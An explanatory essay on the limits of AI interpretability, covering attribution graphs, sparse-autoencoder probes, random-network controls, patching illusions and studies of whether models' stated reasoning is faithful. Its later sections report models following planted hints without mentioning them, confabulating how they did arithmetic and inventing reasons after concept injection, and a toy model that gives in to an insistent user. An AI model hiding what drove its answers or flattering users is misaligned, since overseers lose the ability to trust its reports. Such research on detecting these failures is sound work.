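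Reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly can also show that a label fits those texts, but not whether the feature is active on every text the label fits. Anthropic's researchers collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because the dictionary had split the concept into many features for different contexts. Sometimes a specific feature also replaces a general one in some cases, which can leave, for example, a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. Someone who had labelled it "American cities" might see no activity and wrongly conclude that the text mentions no American city.

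### The limits of attribution graphs

Attribution graphs explain only part of a model's computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are all successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

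An incomplete graph can still be correct in the part it shows. In the example that goes from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". But they also found a shortcut that worked alongside the two-step route, and they report parallel mechanisms on almost every prompt they investigated. The toy case with two routes is therefore close to what usually happens, although real routes often add to each other's effect, with neither enough alone.

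Errors appear in a graph as nodes with arrows going out but none coming in, so the trace stops there. In one test, the researchers gave the model a request in scrambled spelling for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Disguised requests are among the inputs that safety researchers most want to understand.

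Anthropic's researchers also calculate a "completeness score" for each graph, which measures how much of the influence on its important nodes comes from features and tokens rather than errors. For one prompt, a graph pruned to 55 nodes scored 0.70 and a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87. This score differs from the completeness that Wang and colleagues defined because it involves no removals. It reflects only the gaps that appear as error nodes. For instance, a model may invent an answer because something suppressed the features that represent being unable to answer, and a normal graph leaves these out because it shows only active features.

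The error nodes also don't cover attention, which the method holds fixed. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but does not explain why the model attended to that word. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph attributed the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options.

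Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, closed much of this gap. Before some final scaling, a head calculates how strongly to attend from one token to another as

score = xᵀWy

where x and y are the two tokens' activations and W is a matrix that belongs to the head. Writing each activation as a sum of features turns this into

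score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢgⱼ(dᵢᵀWdⱼ) + terms that involve a bias or an error

with strengths fᵢ for the features of the first token and gⱼ for those of the second. Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features. In the Sally example, the relevant heads searched both for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle feature on "Sally" from the calculation in these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts.

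Kamath and colleagues found that, for the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to features for "correct answer". Moving these features to another option changed the model's choice. But error nodes hid how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct, so that earlier step remained unexplained. The method also doesn't automatically explain why a head doesn't attend to other tokens. And it required giving up the original graphs' linear arrows through feed-forward blocks, which may make the new graphs harder to generalise beyond a single prompt.

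Researchers are working on both problems. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes a method for finding the signals that cause a head to attend to a token. The method needs one run of the model and no substitute network, so it avoids the substitute's errors. In *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) of Anthropic report early experiments with sparse autoencoders that work on averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

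### Testing features against ordinary probes

Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers can't count how many a dictionary lacks. Smith and colleagues instead tested whether features help with a practical task, recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests.

Smith and colleagues compared an ordinary linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B with probes that could use only one feature or a few. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples of harmful and harmless requests. They added jailbreaks, texts meant to get around a model's refusals, to some harmful requests. They made others harmless by changing the task, for example to counting the words in the request. The 3,850 test examples came from other collections and used new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as finding synonyms. The researchers expected the ordinary probe to do better on familiar data and the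 feature probes to do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful concepts has less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns.

The linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single features did worse, though some came close. With five or more features, the restricted probes were nearly perfect on familiar data but got worse on unfamiliar data by more than the linear probe did, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Before the comparison, the team had used the features to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as closing brackets, and had removed them. This may have helped the linear probe, which could otherwise have learned the formatting.

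The activations therefore contained nearly everything needed for the task, but small sets of features did not. The test can't show whether the missing information was in the autoencoder's reconstruction error or spread over many other features, because the restricted probes used at most 50 features. Smith and colleagues also leave open whether the autoencoder failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or the model has no single concept of it.

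Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a similar comparison on 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For most of their tests, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary probing methods for each task, then scored that method on separate test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the candidates. This measures what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available, and it prevents the researchers from choosing methods by their test scores.

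With plenty of data, the procedure chose SAE probes on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes gave no average gain when training examples were few or mostly of one class, and in a direct comparison they didn't beat an ordinary probe when some labels were wrong. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as text in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, they often did worse than an ordinary probe, partly because they relied on accidental patterns. On two of those tasks, keeping only the feature that an AI model ranked most relevant raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052.

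A few results point the other way. Smith and colleagues cite a study by Bricken and colleagues in which features had a slight advantage at detecting biology-related misuse. They also cite Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that better ordinary probes can remove this kind of advantage.

### Whether probe tests are a fair test

In the discussion under the DeepMind post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that these experiments test whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts, rather than whether sparse autoencoders decompose activations well. Such a classifier might not generalise better even if the autoencoder had found every concept and reconstructed the activations without error.

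Marks expects interpretability to be most useful where no labelled data can separate the wanted process from the unwanted one. For example, a model might report what it believes or what it thinks the user believes, and its answer is the same either way when the two beliefs match. A probe needs examples where the beliefs differ, but someone who can read the model's features might identify the unwanted process without such examples. Marks and colleagues had used features in this way to make a classifier of short biographies rely less on gender, without data that isolated gender. Deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than expected but maintains that the argument holds.

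The DeepMind researchers replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that a method which had found the right concepts should at least have come close. Other results were also disappointing, including those from attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge.

Marks is right that a low score for a few features isn't a measure of completeness. The results have a narrower relevance to repair, because they give no reason to use features to decide when to steer if labelled examples are available to train an ordinary probe. Marks also doubts that exhaustive explanations would be worth much more than vague ones. This is plausible for correcting a fault that someone has already noticed, as the change from Austin to Sacramento suggests, but much less plausible for showing that a model has no other faults.

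### Why finding no fault proves little

Lindsey and colleagues write that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would provide only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, because they could easily have missed it. A simple calculation gives an idea of the size. Let p be the probability of a fault before the scan and s the probability that the scan finds the fault if there is one. If there are no false alarms, the probability of a fault after a clean scan is

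p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

With p = 10% and s = 25%, the result is 7.7%, so the clean scan has changed the estimate little. With s = 95%, it would be about 0.6%. The 25% comes from the share of prompts that gave satisfying insight, and nobody knows the true detection rate for serious faults.

Ten scans, each with a 25% chance of finding the fault, would also bring the probability down to about 0.6%, but only if the scans were independent. If the dictionary lacks the relevant concept, all ten will miss the fault. Lindsey and colleagues met this problem when they studied how a model writes rhyming poems. In about half of the poems, features for a rhyming word were active before the model began the line, which suggests that it planned the rhyme. In the other half, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned or the dictionary had no features for the planned words.

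The same problem affects Amodei's proposal to scan a model again after treating it. In the toy case, an engineer removes route A and repeats the analysis that found only A. The second scan finds nothing, but the model still gives in to the professor. Only a test of the model's behaviour would reveal this, and only if it included the right prompts.

### Models with mostly zero weights

Some researchers have tried to build models that are easier to explain in full. According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a model's weights would be a natural basis for an explanation that holds on every prompt, because they describe the direct effect of one unit on another in every context. But in ordinary models, superposition makes the weights hard to interpret.

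In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights, and they gradually reduced the number they kept until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections for a researcher to follow.

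They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another registers its type. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

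Gao and colleagues also removed the circuits and left the rest of the model intact, and performance dropped severely. This amounts to the completeness test with K equal to the whole circuit. It would have shown that the explanation {A} is incomplete in the toy case, because the behaviour survives without A. However, it can miss smaller omissions, and it covers only the kind of text in each task. Some neurons in the circuits have other functions outside these tasks.

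One circuit also led to a prediction about ordinary models. To detect whether a list is nested, the sparse model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list should dilute the signal. The sparse model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider it infeasible to build frontier models this way. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be interpreted one by one, far more than in ordinary models, but it also used small models.

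Sparse models might still help to repair ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second test, on whether a line should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so whatever it fails to translate is again missing from the explanation. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by training the sparse model only on text about one important matter, such as deception or refusal. That could help to repair a fault, but developers would already have to suspect the fault to choose the right text.

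## How an analysis of internals can produce a convincing false explanation

The explanations in the previous section were mostly right but incomplete. An analysis can also produce a false explanation that looks just as good. For example, researchers once put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations, and the standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions. A scan tests thousands of small regions, and a few will seem to respond by chance unless the analysis corrects for the number of tests.

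Amodei hopes for an MRI scan for AI, but an fMRI analysis once found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI interpretability has many similar false results, and proposes looking for them by applying each method to networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so if a method explains one as well as it explains a trained network, the explanation is no evidence of anything the trained network learned.

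### Probes on random networks

The salmon paper tests this on BERT, a language model from 2018. Méloux and colleagues trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews, using activations averaged over each text. They then did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights, and calculated

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

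If seven of the 100 random networks match the real one, p is 8/101, or 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

Probes on every layer of the real BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. A random network still turns "wonderful" and "dreadful" into different numbers, so the average activation is a scrambled record of the words in the review, and the probe can learn which words are positive. The probe in the triage study may have worked in a similar way. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks would not reveal the problem, because the probe isn't memorising labels; it is using information that is present in the activations but that the network did nothing to work out.

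Some results do pass this control. In a second test, on parts of speech, BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. In a third, probes on Pythia 160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, and only the layers above were random. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and this fell to about 38% after a pass through the random layers. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, so they add some information about geography, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

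### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights of the same average size and spread. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features per autoencoder, based on texts in which each feature was active. It then used each label to judge whether the feature was active on marked words in further texts. This is a common way to score labels when there are too many for people to check.

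In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. They fell to about chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

Most features from the random networks responded to a single word or a few words. One was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting company. Llama's label for it was about people or entities "possessing or having authority over something". In the trained models, but not the random ones, features became less tied to particular words in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that the usual score doesn't show whether autoencoders have found anything in trained models, not that they find nothing.

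Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model (mainly Gemma 2 2B) and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In their best-known comparison, training could move each dictionary vector only slightly from its random starting point. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on labels, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 on an editing test, compared with 0.72. The editing test uses features from "Tokyo" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris, such as its language.

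The result is weaker than it looks, because vectors that moved only "slightly" could turn by up to 37 degrees. A random vector is almost perpendicular to any given concept, but a turn of 37 degrees can raise the cosine between them to about 0.6. A fairer baseline, which keeps the random vectors fixed, scored 0.57 to 0.62 on the editing test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary autoencoders. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the others don't, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. Measured from that level, fixed random vectors still achieve a third to a half of what trained ones do, despite having learned nothing.

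Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known vectors, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced 71% of the variance. Three found only 7–9% of the true vectors, and the fourth found 43%, nearly all common ones. The test is severe, since about 20 vectors at a time share just 100 dimensions, far fewer than Garg and colleagues' result requires for accurate reading. But it shows that an autoencoder can reproduce activations fairly well and still be mostly wrong about which vectors make them up.

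### Patching along a direction the model does not use

Comparison with random networks is little help when an intervention on a trained model works for the wrong reason. Subspace patching is a form of activation patching that copies only the part of an activation along a direction v of length 1:

h′ = h + (v·s − v·h)v

where h is the current activation and s is the saved one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output by a route the model normally leaves idle.

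Suppose a user asks for French (x = 1) or English (x = −1), and the model writes French if its output is positive. One block has the activation (x, 0). No later layer reads the first entry. The second entry is 0 on every prompt, but later layers would double it and add it to the output if it ever changed. The user's choice reaches the output by another route, so

output = x + 0·h₁ + 2·h₂

For an English request, the activation is h = (−1, 0) and the output is −1. A researcher patches in the activation from a French request, s = (1, 0), along the direction v = (0.71, 0.71). Since v·s is 0.71 and v·h is −0.71, the patch adds 1.41v, which is (1, 1). The activation becomes (0, 1) and the output becomes −1 + 2 = 1, so the model writes French.

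| What the researcher patches | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| First entry | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Second entry | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Both entries | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | 1 |

This block plays no part in determining which language the model uses, but someone who saw only the last row would conclude that it does. The first entry differs between the prompts but has no effect. The mixed direction combines that difference with the influence of the second entry, which could have an effect but never differs between the prompts. The result is an activation that never occurs in normal use.

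Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. To find a direction that carries the order of the two names, they used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it has the wanted effect. Among other places, they searched the feed-forward block at layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task. The block's activation has 3,072 numbers, but it writes only 768 to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation have no effect on the rest of the model. The table shows how far each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A value above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

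| Patch at layer 8 | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

The direction in the block failed two checks. Patching along it had an effect that patching the whole activation did not, and most of that effect disappeared when the part of the direction that cannot influence the output was removed. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also show that a patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to a weight edit like ROME's, which could explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing had not found them.

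### The reply from the method's developers

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". The group, which includes the developers of distributed alignment search, regards these directions as facts about how networks represent things.

Their main argument uses a toy network from the original paper, with activation (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃. The third entry clearly carries the signal. Patching it from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output to 5, but by their calculation, patching only the connected part of that direction gives 1.8. The check for illusions would therefore classify the true explanation as an illusion.

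However, the 1.8 comes from using the connected part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, and with that change the patch gives 5 and the true direction passes. But the false direction, which mixes the first two entries, then passes too, because both directions have the same connected part in a network with a single output number. So the check fails in this toy network by accepting a false explanation, not by rejecting a true one.

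Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch in the feed-forward block changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. One name's lead over the other can shrink by half without changing the answer, for instance when its probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component that removes half the lead matters, because several components usually share a task. The lead averaged about 3.5 logits, so the patch removed roughly 1.6, which is not trivial. Wu and colleagues got nearly the same figures when they repeated the experiment, so the dispute is over what the figures mean.

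Their criticism of another experiment, on factual recall, is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model give the other prompt's answer, and probably would not work for any other fact.

An engineer repairing a model can use a mixed direction for steering if it works reliably. But if the engineer treats the direction as a diagnosis and ablates the block in the French example, the repair will have no effect because the block wasn't contributing anything.

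### When several explanations fit equally well

In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if enough data would determine it. If an experiment measures only the sum a + b, no amount of data will determine a. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests researchers have agreed on.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or by checking for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and outputting 1 if either holds.

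The researchers first looked for circuits that give the right answers with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logical operations, and found an average of 536 different labellings that fitted each circuit. They also tried the opposite order, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network that respond to interventions exactly as one of the algorithms predicts. They found 159 such places, with matches for both algorithms.

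The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Many of these circuits probably differ only by a connection that does nothing, so the counts exaggerate the disagreement. It is more worrying that both algorithms passed the intervention test, because they are different accounts of what the network does. Networks that had to learn up to four operations at once had fewer explanations, so a language model, which has to learn much more, might be less ambiguous than these networks. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should show why.

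There is some evidence that the explanation an analysis produces depends partly on how the analysis is done. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The autoencoders shared about 30% of their features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracted circuits for individual prompts in language models. Circuits built from whole components were much the same even for unrelated tasks, and consisted mostly of the same feed-forward blocks. Circuits built from single neurons varied from prompt to prompt within a task.

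The number of explanations also depends on how freely researchers may translate activations into the steps of an algorithm. Suppose a network stores two inputs, each 0 or 1, as the single number x₁ + 2x₂, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. A table that translates 1 and 2 as "yes" and 0 and 3 as "no" gives the XOR of the inputs, and other tables can give any other operation on them. The table computes these operations, since the network only stores its inputs. According to the salmon paper, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing methods for matching algorithms to networks can, in general, produce explanations even for random networks. Allowing only linear translations prevents much of this, but it may miss concepts that a model does not represent along a line, such as weekdays arranged in a circle.

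Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions, and Méloux and colleagues consider whether interpretability researchers could likewise accept several explanations of a model. Researchers could do so when the explanations lead to the same repair. But in the earlier example of the model that gives in to an insistent professor, an engineer would remove route A under one explanation and route B under the other.

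### Why a successful intervention is not proof

A successful intervention supports an explanation only to the extent that it would have failed if the explanation were false. Suppose a researcher gives an explanation a 50% chance of being true, and the intervention would work 90% of the time if the explanation is true and 60% of the time if it is false. Success then raises the probability that the explanation is true only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. If the intervention would work only 5% of the time with a false explanation, success raises the probability to about 95%. The experiments with random dictionaries and mixed directions suggest that interventions based on false explanations succeed fairly often.

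*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the intervention does exactly what the explanation predicts. A translation model chooses the masculine form for "the doctor" in Spanish, and one neuron controls the choice. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Switching it off changes the translation either way. If it represents "doctor", the model is biased and the neuron is a good target for repair. If it represents "male", the repair would damage the model's handling of sentences that say the person is a man. The two explanations can only be distinguished by testing the neuron on a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor, or a doctor who isn't a man.

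### What the statistical remedies rule out

*Random controls* rule out the possibility that the input text, the architecture or the method would have produced the result without any learning. They take little enough compute to use on large models. Twenty random versions are enough to reach p = 1/21, just under 0.05, and some, such as a random rotation of the residual stream, need at most one run of the model. The geography test, which kept the trained embeddings, showed that the choice of control matters. Random controls cannot show which of two explanations of what the model learned is correct.

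*Competing hypotheses* address this, but only for explanations that someone has thought of. The researcher has to find a test for which the explanations predict different results. In the professor example, the researcher could switch on route A alone, using a prompt in which the user is neither a professor nor insistent. The real model gives in, while someone who believed that only route B exists would predict no change. Adding tests like this can only reduce the number of explanations that fit. In a large model, where routes may be active in some contexts and not in others, nobody knows in advance which tests are needed.

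*Held-out predictions* are predictions about prompts that weren't used to find the explanation. They rule out explanations that only fit the original examples, such as a direction trained on one pair of facts. They are more convincing when they are surprising, like the prediction that a second "Mary" would confuse GPT-2 small. But if the new prompts all share a coincidental pattern with the old ones, such as every doctor being a man, a false explanation will pass again.

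*Preregistration* stops researchers from choosing the measure, the layer or the pass mark after seeing which one works. But it cannot improve a poor test. In the sign-error study, all the predictions for Phi-4 passed even though the researchers had probably picked the wrong layers.

When several explanations remain, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all of them instead of choosing one. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. The recommendation still applies to work that aims only to be useful, because a tool can do well on a benchmark that a random control would also pass.

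## Why a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong

The false explanations in the previous section came from researchers' analyses. A developer can also ask the model why it gave an answer, which takes almost no effort and needs no access to its activations. The reply is usually fluent and sensible, but that is weak evidence that it is true. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people or matches how they would reason, and *faithful* if it reflects the process behind the model's decision. Faithfulness in this sense is stricter than the faithfulness of a circuit, which concerns only performance. The paper cites evidence that people often find models' explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

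Suppose a model rejects a job applicant and explains that the applicant has too little experience. If it accepts the same application under a different name, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A developer who believed it might add training examples on how to judge experience, and the model could still treat the two names differently.

### Explaining an answer is a new computation

A language model produces an explanation like any other text, by predicting one token after another. When a user asks why it gave an answer, the model processes the conversation again, including that answer, and predicts a suitable explanation. Ordinary training favours explanations that resemble human ones or that people like, but does not compare them with the activations that led to the answer. The model can therefore do well in training by working out a justification from the question and the answer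 alone, even if it reached the answer another way.

A model has access to some of the process behind its outputs but little access to the rest. Its attention blocks can read the activations of earlier tokens, including those that led to the answer, so Herrewijnen and colleagues go too far when they argue that models have no access to this process. But an attention block at layer 30 can read only what was in those tokens' residual streams at the start of layer 30. If a model with 64 layers works out its answer at layer 60, only the last four layers can read how it did so, and little computation is left to put this into words.

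Reasoning that a model writes before answering is more closely connected to the answer than an explanation written afterwards, because each written step becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow. But the answer may still depend on something the written steps leave out.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found a clear mismatch with the model's own account. The attribution graph showed two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. The other finds the last digit, using a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the two paths determine the answer: if the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for instance, the only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95.

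When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This method is correct, but the model had not used it, so its account was a confabulation. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic in its own layers without any such guide.

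The difference would matter for a repair. Suppose the model sometimes answered 85. Its account would imply that it had failed to carry the 1, so an engineer would look for the part that carries. The graph contains no such part. It suggests instead that the last digit was right and the estimate was ten too low, so the engineer should work on the path that estimates. Like all such graphs, this one is incomplete and can't rule out a carrying step elsewhere, but it does show that the model's account left out work that the model did.

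### Tests that plant a hint

Creating a cause and checking whether the model reports it is easier than tracing an answer in this way. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by planting misleading patterns in prompts, such as sample questions arranged so that the right answer was always (A). The models followed the pattern but gave other reasons for their answers.

Anthropic adapted the method in 2025 for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours (C) or a leaked answer key. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in an average of 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. The Decoder's *Anthropic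 study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports lower rates for potentially harmful prompts (20% for Claude and 29% for R1) and for harder questions.

These models could answer the questions without writing out any reasoning, and Anthropic's researchers limit their conclusion to such cases. When a task is too hard to do without written steps, the steps probably reveal more about how the model reached its answer.

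The rates also depend on how researchers word the hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) used the same six types of hint but made several more explicit. Its leaked answer key, for example, came with an instruction to use the information. The paper warns that this may raise both how often models follow hints and how often they mention them. When a hint is correct, a model that switches to the right answer may also have reached it by working through the problem a second time rather than by following the hint. So a developer can't treat 25% as a fixed property of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, let alone of later models. The newest models still follow hints, though recent Claude models follow wrong ones less often than their predecessors did. Many commercial models now show only a summary of their reasoning, which makes new rates hard to compare with old ones.

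In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted thoughts directly into models' reasoning. One example was a decision to leave out Einstein, either because he was human and the model hated humans or for a milder reason about pseudo-scientific groups. The inserted thoughts changed what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose them.

The lowest rates come from explanations that models gave after answering. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each with an added sentence stating that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how much more often the models chose that option when the sentence was added, and how often their explanations attributed the answer to the expert.

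| Model | Increase in choosing the named option | Explanations that mention the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |

These are small models, and their explanations had little room to mention the expert's suggestion because they were at most 48 tokens long and began with "Because". The figures therefore don't show that models have become less open since 2025. Even when a model mentions the suggestion, that doesn't prove the suggestion decided the answer. Qwen3 8B mentioned the expert in 16.7% of the cases where it resisted the suggestion, but in only 3.1% of the cases where it followed it.

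### What a missing mention cannot show

Eftekharizadeh points out that when a hint changes a model's answer but the explanation leaves it out, the hint may still have influenced which arguments the model gave. Similarly, an employee who knows which supplier the boss prefers may list that supplier's advantages without mentioning the preference. A reader cannot tell from the transcript whether the hint shaped the explanation or the model made up the explanation without using it.

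To find out which was happening, Eftekharizadeh kept the question and the answer fixed, changed only which wrong option the expert had supposedly chosen, and looked inside the models for anything that carried this change into the explanation. A search for a few responsible components failed because the signal was too weak. Activation patching did change the explanation, but nearly all of the effect came from the patching itself, regardless of which option the expert had named. Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run shifted the explanation's first-token probabilities by 0.194, while copying them from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted them by 0.189.

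The best evidence was a direction that almost perfectly identified the option the expert named. In one model, intervening along it changed the start of the explanation more than intervening along a random direction did, and many researchers would have accepted that as proof. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels and fitted another direction by the same procedure, so that it carried no information about the expert's choice. This scrambled-label direction still reproduced 61–76% of the effect, when the criterion set in advance required less than 50%. A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, met the criterion on one measure. However, the real and scrambled directions had changed its activations by different amounts, and changing the expert's choice had also made the expert disagree with the answer.

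The paper therefore concludes that the explanations' use of the hint is "not established", a weaker claim than saying they did not use it. The difference matters for correcting the explanations. If information about the hint is active while the model explains itself, a little training might be enough to make the model report the hint. Otherwise, training would first have to connect the explanation with the cause.

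### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Planted hints are part of the text, so a model could report them by rereading the prompt. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic changed the model's activations instead. Lindsey took a model's activation for a prompt like "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average for prompts about other words, and used the result as a steering vector. Lindsey had told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one and what the thought was about.

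A model steered towards bread soon writes about bread, and could then infer from its own words that something had happened. A trial therefore counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one. Steering also did not make the model answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

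Success depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection. Even in successful trials, the experiment confirmed only that the model had detected the injection and correctly named the concept. Its added remark that the thought felt "overly intense" may have been confabulated.

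In a second experiment, the model's report depended on its internal activations but was still false. Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for thinking of bread.

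### How models notice an injection

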